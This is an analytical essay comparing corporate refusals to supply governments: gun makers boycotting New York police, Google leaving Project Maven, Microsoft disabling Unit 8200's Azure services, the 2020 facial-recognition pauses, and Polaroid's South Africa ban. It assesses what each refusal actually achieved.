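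There is some evidence on the other side, most of it weak. York Arms, a small manufacturer, canceled its orders from New York agencies but did not say how many there were or what they were worth. The Statesman also reported that other departments, especially in New York City, were affected, but nobody there would speak on the record. If any of them lost a large contract, neither the police nor the companies made it public.

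The strongest example is a .50-caliber semi-automatic rifle. After Barrett stopped selling to New York, the NYPD asked Serbu for one to evaluate. Serbu declined because private New Yorkers could no longer buy that model. According to Matheson, Serbu and Barrett were the only two companies making semi-automatic rifles in that caliber, so together they could cut off the supply. He took this as a sign that small companies were joining the boycott instead of filling the gaps. This held for a specialized rifle that few officers would ever use, but the three usual suppliers of pistols, which nearly all officers carry, never stopped selling to the department. In January 2014, a year after the SAFE Act, the NYPD's 34,500 officers were still choosing among three pistols, each from a different manufacturer, according to NRA-ILA (2014), the NRA's lobbying arm.

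Asked whether the boycott put the public at risk, Tom Spithaler, the sales director of Olympic Arms, replied, "There will always be other companies who are willing to sell." He meant to be reassuring, but he also conceded that the boycott could not keep New York from buying anything it badly wanted.

### Why so many companies could afford to join

Police are a small part of the American gun market. In 2000 there were about 500,000 police officers. If each needed a new pistol every ten years, police bought about 50,000 a year, in a market of more than a million. The share was probably even smaller for a company that made specialty rifles or ran an online shop. EFI's president, Melinda Meador, put all government sales at about a tenth of her business, and New York could have been only a fraction of that. The retailer J&G Sales expected to lose some revenue. Olympic Arms' previous sales to New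 York were unknown, but Gun Owners of America's *Olympic Arms Stops All Sales to NY LEOs* suggested the sentiment mattered most.

Companies that withheld rifles from police that spring could also easily sell them to private buyers. Stag Arms, a Connecticut manufacturer, had two years' worth of orders waiting. A company with that backlog loses almost nothing by turning down a police department.

In return, DoubleStar got publicity. Its announcement drew almost 3,000 Facebook "likes" in a day. Orchid Advisors, whose clients are gun companies, discussed the boycott as a new form of advertising, with lists of participating companies working "like a mini sales force" to steer customers to them. It wondered whether the free publicity would make up for the lost police sales, but could not tell because most gun makers are privately held and publish little about their finances.

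Some of these companies surely meant what they said. Barrett had kept up his refusal for a decade before such refusals were popular, and Guns & Ammo thought it had cost him a great deal of profit. But the list was long mostly because joining it cost little, and a refusal that costs little and pleases customers doesn't show how long a company would hold out if it started to lose money.

Guns & Ammo argued that the longer the list grew, the more likely states were to rethink their laws or end up arming their police with "sharp sticks." That is true only if each new name is a seller the police would otherwise have used. Many of the names were dealers, silencer makers and small rifle shops that had perhaps never sold a gun to a New York department. Signatures from Glock, Smith & Wesson and SIG Sauer would have mattered more to the NYPD than the 142 on the list. The opposite happened with facial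 recognition in 2020, when the well-known firms withdrew and left the specialists as suppliers.

Even if the three pistol makers had joined the boycott, it might not have been enough. Under the rule that most companies adopted, they could have kept selling pistols to the New York police and withheld only the larger magazines. With smaller magazines, officers would have had to reload more often until the police found another supplier.

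### Whether the law changed

New York did not repeal the SAFE Act. It did back away from the act's seven-round magazine limit, as Matheson's account of the boycott mentions, but for a practical reason. Manufacturers did not make seven-round magazines, as Cuomo admitted, so officials looked for a way to permit ten-round magazines that owners could load with no more than seven rounds. A court later found the seven-round limit unconstitutional. The state's ban on assault weapons and on magazines of more than ten rounds was still in force in 2026, when the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Stops Sale of Gun Accessory that Aided Buffalo Shooter* referred to it.

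Other states also resisted industry pressure, even when jobs were at stake. Magpul, a Colorado maker of ammunition magazines, warned in a full-page newspaper advertisement that it would take 600 jobs out of the state if legislators limited magazines to 15 rounds. Colorado passed the limit anyway.

None of the companies seems to have announced that it had resumed sales to the police. They could have resumed quietly, though, because private companies do not have to name their customers and nobody was checking the lists against police purchases. At least two publicly kept the policy. Barrett's new owners reaffirmed it, and on June 30, 2026, the rifle maker CMMG renewed its own version in *Law Enforcement Sales In Restricted States* (2026), the day before new bans took effect in Virginia and Rhode Island. CMMG makes an exception for any department whose chief or sheriff publicly declares in writing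 that he will not enforce the ban. Police can meet that condition themselves, whereas the boycotters of 2013 had mostly made them wait for the legislature to give way.

Knighton (2026), in *CMMG Lays Down Law for Law Enforcement in Anti-Gun States*, applauded CMMG and wanted every manufacturer to follow its example, arguing that states would have to act if enough departments had trouble buying guns. He admitted he did not know how much difference one company would make. According to WTVR's *AR-style rifles back on display in some gun stores*, a judge temporarily blocked the Virginia ban that summer while the US Supreme Court prepared to hear challenges to similar laws in Illinois and Connecticut, and the NRA expects a ruling in 2027.

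## One company refusing alone: Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

None of the 142 participants in the boycott of the New York police made the department's pistols. Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025, by contrast, were each a major supplier doing work that a military customer valued, and each stopped that work while its competitors carried on.

### Google and Project Maven

Google signed its contract for Project Maven in September 2017. The deal was part of cloud chief Diane Greene's effort to break into government sales, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The software helped people detect and identify targets in drone footage. Google's executives maintained that the work was non-offensive and would save lives, Firstpost reported.

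The technology site Gizmodo revealed the project in March 2018, and employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy against such work (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). "Google should not be in the business of war," the signers wrote (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). They also thought the technology was too immature for decisions about killing. More than 4,600 people signed, and at least 13 employees resigned.

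On June 1, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The signers also received an email that day saying the company "will not pursue similar DoD contracts," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google finished the work it had agreed to do, so its tools stayed in Maven for another nine months.

Days later, Google published a set of AI principles that named four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

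- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google added that it would keep working with the military in other areas. These rules were much narrower than what the petitioners had wanted, which was for the company to stay out of warfare altogether. It isn't clear that the rules would have prohibited Maven. An engineer who had resigned would probably have said that picking out targets directly helps to injure people, but executives had been calling the same work non-offensive for months.

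The Pentagon kept Maven going without Google. Palantir now supplies the system, and American forces used it in the 2026 war on Iran, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) mentions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Google's withdrawal therefore didn't deny the Pentagon anything in the long run, and it didn't win new terms because Google hadn't asked for any.

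The refusal was more effective at keeping Google's own product out of the work. Google left Maven on schedule, and its public pledge against weapons and unlawful surveillance lasted almost seven years. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge from its website. In 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal, but the company went ahead.

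Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, explains why the staff had lost much of their power. An employee who had quit over Maven told her Google had learned from the episode. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs across the industry had also made workers easier to replace, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, said automation was shrinking the workforce further.

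In 2018, Google was responding to pressure from its employees, and its pledge was only as strong as their ability to make trouble for the company. Nobody outside Google had a right to enforce it. The Pentagon only had to remain a large customer to get the pledge withdrawn.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's refusal began with an investigation published on August 6, 2025, by The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

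Before the project, the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and the company's engineers helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. It could then store the calls of millions of people. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour."

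Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the army had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said that it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. According to the leaked documents, servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

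Microsoft disputed much of this. It described its work with the unit as cybersecurity, said that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and denied having known that anyone was using its services to spy on civilians. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had ever stored or processed data for it.

In May 2025, after reporting by the Associated Press, Microsoft admitted selling cloud and advanced AI services to Israel's armed forces during the war in Gaza, but said an internal review had found "no evidence" that they were used to target or harm people, according to SecurityWeek. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and noted that its standard terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

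The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers that it won't read their data. On September 25, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the Defense Ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but the press identified it as Unit 8200.

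The facts Microsoft confirmed are enough to discredit the army's denial about storage, but they do not establish what the files contained or whether anyone used them to choose targets. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, does not change the factual findings. It adds that the company gave ministry officials a chance to show that their use of the disabled services had complied with its terms.

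Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A cloud company that does not look at its customers' data is unlikely to discover a forbidden use unless somebody leaks it. Drug makers also struggled to detect forbidden uses when prisons bought through intermediaries, but they could at least trace shipments.

### What the cutoff achieved

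The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, seven weeks before Microsoft's cutoff, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to the paper's questions, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' conduct. Microsoft's June 2026 summary cites only press reports for the planned move to "a competing cloud platform." Nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings are now.

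Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, reported that Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, and that moving to another provider would take time. In its analysis *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, Ynet said there was no easy alternative and estimated that a switch could take months. But it also named Amazon, Google and Oracle, whose leaders openly support Israel, as possible replacements.

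One of +972's sources had said that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure, so the army may have needed Microsoft less than the size of the archive suggests. Other sources said that military servers alone could not hold it. Either way, the cutoff probably delayed the unit by some months and made its work less convenient.

Microsoft enforced its existing terms rather than bargaining for new ones, and the ministry made no public concession. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company will change its own procedures by vetting national security contracts more closely before signing them and reviewing how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. Sources told Davies and Abraham that the inquiry had examined whether some staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military.

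The refusal did most for the third aim, keeping Microsoft's product out of a practice the company forbids, but it achieved that only in part. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and AI, including translation. Translation matters because, in The Decoder's account of the reporting, the military had used Azure to transcribe and translate what its surveillance collected. Microsoft cannot see what other units do with the same tools. It apparently had doubts about them, since Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that it went on to investigate other units. The head of Microsoft Israel and several managers who dealt with governance left in 2026, and Microsoft France took over the office for a time.

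Microsoft was also under more kinds of pressure than Google had been in 2018. Employees interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's conference in May 2025. In July, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares demanded a review of how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. The servers were in Europe, where Globes says the company feared legal trouble. Because European regulators were a possible threat, stopping may have been less risky for Microsoft as well as more principled.

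Microsoft has probably lost some Israeli business because of its refusal. Globes reported in May 2026 that military computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the Defense Ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale. Some of that would have happened anyway. Microsoft had lost a government-wide cloud contract in 2021, and Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) links that loss to the steady movement of ministries to the winning bidders. The Finance Ministry's decision to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent fits that trend at least as well as it fits retaliation.

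### How the Nimbus contract prevents a boycott

Microsoft lost the Project Nimbus contract to Amazon and Google. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* reported at the time that Israel had chosen the two companies to move the data of its ministries, public authorities and army to the cloud. Swissinfo's *Google’s business dealings with Israel* values the contract at $1.2 billion.

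The terms became public in October 2025, a month after Microsoft's cutoff, when The Guardian, +972 and Local Call published another investigation. They had obtained Israeli Finance Ministry documents that included a finalized version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site that republished the findings, describes two unusual demands. The first bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. The second requires them to secretly notify Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data.

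The first demand also rules out suspending service, and it protects security services and military units as well as civilian agencies. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Israeli officials had considered the risk of boycotts and lawsuits well before either happened. +972 quotes a 2022 opinion from the Justice Ministry warning that French and German laws, which require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. Amazon and Google also promised to build data centers inside Israel, and Globes explains this as a way to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

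Terms like these can prevent a boycott before anyone has a reason to start one. A supplier usually decides whether to withdraw when it learns of a use it finds wrong. Under Nimbus, the companies had to give up that option in 2021, when any objection was still hypothetical and they were competing for a large contract. A bidder that insists on a right to stop can lose to one that does not. Globes says that Microsoft, unlike the two winners, has not agreed to let security forces use its technology so extensively, but it does not claim that this is why Microsoft lost.

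The method works only for a buyer with several capable suppliers competing for its business. It also has a reasonable justification, because Nimbus serves civilian ministries as well as the military, and no government wants a protest in Seattle or San Francisco to disrupt its public services.

Microsoft had sold Azure to the Defense Ministry on its standard commercial terms, which ban mass surveillance, so it could disable the subscriptions and say that it was enforcing the contract. Google and Amazon would apparently have to break their contracts to do the same. In May 2026 the EFF, an American digital rights group, held up Microsoft as an example to both companies, but under the reported terms of their contracts, they would risk a lawsuit by following it.

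Google signed Nimbus while its 2018 principles were still in force. Those principles governed the AI that Google itself would design or deploy, so it could still sell general cloud services to a customer who might use them to build something the principles forbade. Google has said that it does not sell its tools for military purposes and that customers must not misuse them. This is hard to reconcile with a contract that covers military units and, according to the leaked documents, takes away the company's power to act on misuse. Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against the contract.

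A later leak shows Israel's army using Amazon in much the way Microsoft had objected to. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that a military software department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, on images of Palestinians. The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев*, a Russian-language summary, adds that the year before, the department had moved large databases into an isolated part of Amazon's Tel Aviv cloud, which the army received through Nimbus. According to *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), a sharply critical article about the same documents, the department told Amazon about the upload in advance.

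Amazon replied that it does not see what customers store in its cloud and does not discuss customers without their consent. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon under Nimbus, another investigation like The Guardian's might expose them again, but Amazon would have no contractual right to cut the unit off.

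## Facial recognition and the American police, 2020

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all backed away from supplying American police with facial recognition software, whereas Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025 each acted alone. The software compares a photograph of a face with a database and suggests likely matches. Police use it mainly to identify suspects caught on camera, by searching collections of mug shots or driver's license photos.

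Civil rights groups had already spent two years asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the software, Rekognition, on photographs of members of Congress. Rekognition matched 28 of them to mug shots of other people (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Amazon replied that the ACLU had chosen too low a setting. It continued to let police buy the software, though Andy Jassy, who ran the company's cloud business, said that Amazon would cut off customers if it had documented cases of them breaking the law or infringing civil liberties (Frontline, *Amazon AWS CEO Andy Jassy Defends Facial Recognition Sales*).

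On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and weeks of protest followed. Facial recognition played no part in his death, but studies had found that it misidentified people with dark skin far more often than others, so it was an obvious target for people protesting racism in policing.

### Three announcements in four days

On June 8, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five Democrats in Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Bernoff reprints the letter in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Krishna asked for "a national dialogue" on whether the police should use the technology at all, but did not say what would lead IBM to offer the software again. He also recommended body cameras and data analytics for the police.

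IBM had less to give up than the letter implied. It had already removed facial recognition from its publicly available programming tools in September 2019, as Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement* notes. It also planned to keep supporting clients who already had the software, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

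Amazon followed on Wednesday with a post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Three organizations that help find missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the service. Amazon hoped the moratorium "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules."

Digital rights campaigners then turned to Microsoft. On June 11, 2020, its president, Brad Smith, said at a Washington Post event that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights."

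| | IBM, June 8 | Amazon, June 10 | Microsoft, June 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it withheld | General-purpose facial recognition, from all customers | Facial recognition, from police | Facial recognition, from US police departments |
| How long | No end date | One year | Until Congress acted |
| Condition for returning | None given | None, but it hoped for new rules | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
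| Federal agencies | Treated like other customers | Not mentioned | No commitment |

These were parallel refusals, which antitrust law allows. Each company chose its own terms, and nothing suggests that any had made promises to the others. IBM's announcement still put pressure on its rivals, because a company that kept quiet that week had to explain why.

The promises about federal agencies were the weakest. Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police* reported that Amazon had not said it would stop working with the FBI or immigration officials. A week after his announcement, Smith declined to rule out sales to federal law enforcement. He said no such agency was then using Microsoft's software, and that the government did much besides policing. The day before, the ACLU had released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell its product to the Drug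 Enforcement Administration, which ran a pilot but had not bought it by November 2018 (FedScoop's *Microsoft president won't commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*).

Even this limited refusal annoyed the White House. Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, tweeted that the government should bar Microsoft from federal contracts, and President Trump retweeted him. "It was a tweet," Smith said when asked about it.

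### How much police business they had

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on June 11 that the company did not sell facial recognition to American police departments because of its existing principles. He publicly promised that it would not do so until a national law governed the technology.

Amazon had a little police business in facial recognition. It had publicly acknowledged only one police client (Menegus, *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*). The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had built a mobile app on Rekognition in 2017 and paid about $10 a month for the service (TechRadar, *Amazon facial recognition tech is being used by US police departments*). Amazon had hoped for much more, and gave the police in Orlando, Florida, a lot of free attention because it wanted the city to serve as a demonstration for others. In June 2020 it was therefore giving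 up mainly business that it hoped to win.

Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the three companies innovators but "not very significant players in the product market." Gartner counted more than 80 sellers of facial recognition worldwide in 2019. About one in four American state or local police departments had access to the technology by 2016, according to researchers at Georgetown University. Nearly all of those departments' main suppliers were still selling to them on June 12.

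If the boycott was meant to deny the police facial recognition, it could not have succeeded. The gun makers of 2013 had been in the same position, though few were as well known.

### The companies that kept selling

CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* reported that five specialist companies intended to keep their police customers: Clearview AI, NEC and Ayonix of Japan, Cognitec of Germany and iOmniscient of Australia. Several of their executives thought the larger companies had acted for political reasons.

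Rustom Kanga, the chief executive of iOmniscient, supported the protests and considered some American policing "unduly brutal," but he blamed management. He argued that taking technology away from officers would not fix the problem and that they needed it to find lost children and stop terrorists. Sadi Vural of Ayonix, which had 60 to 70 police contracts worldwide, saw no reason not to sell to police departments and called them "good customers." NEC's American president, Mark Ikeno, expressed grief and anger over Floyd's death and said the company would work with the police to make society safer and more just. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, spoke of protecting children and victims of fraud.

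Cognitec's marketing manager said that police should use facial recognition only to generate leads. The manager also said that the company no longer offered a version for identifying suspects in the field, but its website still listed that product.

All of these reasons may have been sincere, but the companies also had a commercial one. Facial recognition was "their bread and butter," Ingelbrecht said, and they had much more to lose than Amazon or Microsoft. Cognitec would have had little left without facial recognition, while IBM had many other businesses.

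Clearview worried campaigners more than any other supplier. It had copied 3 billion images from the internet to build its database, and Twitter, Google and Facebook had sent it letters demanding that it stop. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to the database. All of this happened before Amazon paused its sales to the police in June 2020, so the pause cannot explain how Clearview got those customers.

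### How the promises held up

Amazon's June 10 post referred simply to police use, but by June 26 the company's service terms had narrowed the moratorium to criminal investigations, as Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found by comparing archived copies of the page.

In May 2021, shortly before the one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely. The company gave no reason, but AI Business (2021) noted that Congress had passed no meaningful law on the subject. The ACLU welcomed the extension and said the dangers were the same as a year earlier.

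The moratorium was still in force in 2026. Under the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, it covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to look for missing people. The same terms require law enforcement agencies that compare faces in criminal investigations to disclose this publicly and to have a trained person make any decision that affects someone's liberty. These rules would apply to nobody if the moratorium covered all law enforcement, so either Amazon wrote them for after the moratorium ends, or it does not count agencies like the FBI as police departments.

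The FBI is a Rekognition customer. In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found in a Justice Department inventory that the bureau was customizing the service to search lawfully acquired images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information." Rekognition can detect a gun without comparing any faces, so this does not prove that the FBI uses it for facial recognition. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. Amazon replied that it had imposed the moratorium on "police departments" and denied relaxing it. The FBI declined to comment.

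A lawsuit in St. Louis raises a more basic doubt about whether Amazon can enforce its own rule. In December 2020, six months into the moratorium, attackers badly injured a transit security guard. A detective submitted a grainy picture of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a medical mask, to the regional facial recognition system. The system returned several possible matches, including Christopher Gatlin, whom nobody had suspected. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and he spent about 17 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. In August 2026 he added Amazon to his suit, alleging that the system ran on Rekognition (Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*).

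Amazon answered that its terms forbid such a search, but that it does not look at customers' content and so does not know what the St. Louis police did. If Gatlin is right, police broke the moratorium in its first year or so, and Amazon learned of it from a court filing. Microsoft had the same difficulty knowing how Unit 8200 used its services.

A former employee, Charles Forrest, has accused Amazon of knowingly breaking its moratorium on police use of Rekognition. In a British employment case, he claimed that the company had sold the software to police in the United Kingdom, who had used it on millions of mug shots. Amazon denies breaching the moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, though its first response stressed that it had no legal obligation to maintain one.

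Microsoft's rules grew stricter. From June 2022, new customers had to apply before they could use facial recognition (Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). In 2024, the company spelled out that American police could not use Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, for facial recognition either (Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*). Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for all its AI services forbids police anywhere to run real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras worn on patrol.

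The same code settled the question that Smith had avoided in 2020. It bans the use of facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department in the United States." The ban does not cover federal agencies, including those that enforce immigration law, though Microsoft would still have to approve them as customers. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* lists approved uses for governments, such as responding to emergencies or helping to prosecute a suspect who is already under arrest.

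IBM's promise had sounded the most sweeping, but the company returned to the facial recognition business within about three years. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million British Home Office contract to provide facial matching for immigration control, passports, visas and police investigations (Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear*). IBM told the press that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment" (WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023)).

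That defense depends on the phrase "general purpose," which most readers of the 2020 letter probably overlooked. A system built to order for one government is not general-purpose software, so IBM kept to the letter's wording. But Krishna had told Congress he was worried about mass surveillance and racial profiling, and a national database used by both police and border officials raises those worries at least as much as an off-the-shelf product does.

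The three companies did moderately well at keeping their own products out of American police work. Microsoft has the best record, although it started with no police customers. Amazon has formally kept its rule in place for six years but cannot say whether customers have obeyed it.

### Waiting for Congress

Like most of the gun makers in 2013, Microsoft set a condition that the police could not meet themselves. The police had other suppliers, so they had little reason to lobby Congress for a law.

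Amazon suspended sales of Rekognition to police for one year, which gave legislators who opposed regulation an incentive to wait. If Congress did nothing in that time, Amazon would be free to resume sales. Extending the suspension indefinitely in 2021 removed that incentive, but it also removed the only date by which anyone had to act.

Microsoft set no deadline, so it had to refuse for as long as Congress failed to act. Six years later, Microsoft still cites its pledge of June 11, 2020 on its website as the reason American police cannot use the service. The condition is also vague, so Microsoft would have to judge for itself whether a new law was grounded in human rights, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

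Campaigners suspected that this interest explained the whole approach. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said that Amazon and Microsoft wanted regulation "because they want their corporate lawyers to help write the legislation." A law passed by Washington State in March 2020 gave some support to that view. It required police to get a warrant to use facial recognition in investigations, except in emergencies, and required suppliers to open their products to testing. Its author, State Senator Joe Nguyen, was also a Microsoft employee. Smith recommended the law as a national model, while privacy advocates thought it should have gone further.

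Congress had started work before the companies acted. Democrats introduced the Justice in Policing Act on June 8, the day of IBM's letter, in which Krishna praised the bill. One clause would have required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition on body camera footage. Amazon cited Congress's apparent readiness to act as a reason for its pause. Later that month, Democrats introduced a broader bill that would have barred federal agencies from using the technology and made it much harder for state and local police to do so.

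Neither bill became law. In September 2026, five Democratic members of Congress were still seeking a moratorium. Their bill would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and withhold some grants from states that did not pass similar bans (Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use biometric surveillance (Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

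Cities did more, but it is hard to credit the companies. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition before the protests. Boston followed in late June 2020, about two weeks after the three announcements, but it was already considering a ban when they came. The protests pushed city councils and companies in the same direction at the same time, and the companies had resisted the same demands for two years until the protests began. Most likely, the protests caused the pause and sped up Boston's ban, and the pause added a little to the pressure on politicians.

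### Whether refusing left the police to worse suppliers

Smith raised the best-known objection to the boycott while announcing that Microsoft had joined it. He warned that if all the responsible companies were to "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand," the result would serve neither the national interest nor Black Americans. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) gives a longer transcript, which makes clear that Smith wanted Congress to pass a law binding every company, including those that stayed in the market, and was not arguing for Microsoft to sell.

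Meyer and Murray (2020), in *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*, saw the pause as a warning about China, where privacy concerns carry less weight. American police did not end up needing Chinese suppliers, as none of the five companies that told CNN they would keep selling to police was Chinese.

The objection assumes that police moved from careful suppliers to careless ones, but the three companies had very few police customers to lose. Police mostly lost the chance to buy from Microsoft later. That might have mattered, since Microsoft's algorithms had ranked first or second on most measures when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, tested submissions from about 150 companies in 2018. Neither IBM nor Amazon had submitted any. But NEC, which stayed in the police market, also ranked among the most accurate,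 and NIST found no detectable demographic bias in one of its algorithms.

A better algorithm would also have prevented only some of the harm. In January 2025, The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested at least one person on the software's suggestion without independent evidence. Many of these departments were breaking their own policies. A careful supplier could write rules against this, as Amazon has, but it would still depend on the police to follow them. Smith's objection is stronger on data collection, because Microsoft and Amazon had nothing like Clearview's database of images copied without permission. Even if they had stayed in the market, though, only a law could have stopped Clearview from selling that database.

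Supporters of the refusal expected it to change what politicians and the public would accept. Lauren Sarkesian of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group, said that three major developers had acknowledged the problem and that this "should serve as a wake-up call to policymakers" (New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020)). A sociologist at the University of Essex told Computer Weekly that once IBM had withdrawn, it became harder to dismiss regulation as an attack on innovation.

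Events since then have given this argument little support at the federal level, and police use did not fall in any obvious way. Detroit's police, who had bought their system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, the year after the pause and their busiest on record. The number dropped to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Lawsuits by people the police had wrongly arrested were a major reason for the drop, and a 2024 settlement required the department to tighten its rules (Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*).

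Milwaukee's police stopped all use of facial recognition in February 2026, the day after residents testified against it for more than three hours. A member of the city's Fire and Police Commission warned about the cost of settlements like Detroit's, and the commission was considering ordering the department to stop. The department had no contract with a supplier. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that it sent pictures to other agencies that had the software and asked them to run the searches. A supplier's refusal to sell to Milwaukee would therefore not have stopped the searches.

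## Technology companies against foreign governments: South Africa, Hong Kong and Russia

A national government has more ways to get around a supplier's refusal than a city police department like Milwaukee's. It can buy from a foreign rival, hide the real user behind an intermediary, or copy the product without permission. South Africa used the first two methods, and Russia has used all three. Hong Kong's police wanted the account records of particular people, which are harder to replace because only the company running the account holds them.

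The companies that refused these governments usually had the approval of their own government, which in part required the refusal. Google lacked that support in 2018.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, Africans had to carry passbooks that controlled their movement into the cities. In 1970, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, two Black employees of Polaroid in the United States, discovered that the South African government was using Polaroid's products to make the passbook photographs. They demanded that the company stop all sales to South Africa until apartheid ended, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*.

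Polaroid adopted a narrower policy, which it called its "experiment." It banned sales to the South African government, including the army and police, but kept selling to everyone else there. It also promised higher wages and more training at its distributors. The company fired both Williams and Hunter.

The ban depended on Polaroid's distributor, Frank and Hirsch, which kept selling the government film for passbooks. The sales became public only in 1977, when The Boston Globe reported them. Polaroid then dropped the distributor and ended its direct sales to the country. UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*, which summarizes a broadcast on the case, dates the decision to November 21, 1977, and calls Polaroid the first major American company to leave South Africa for political reasons.

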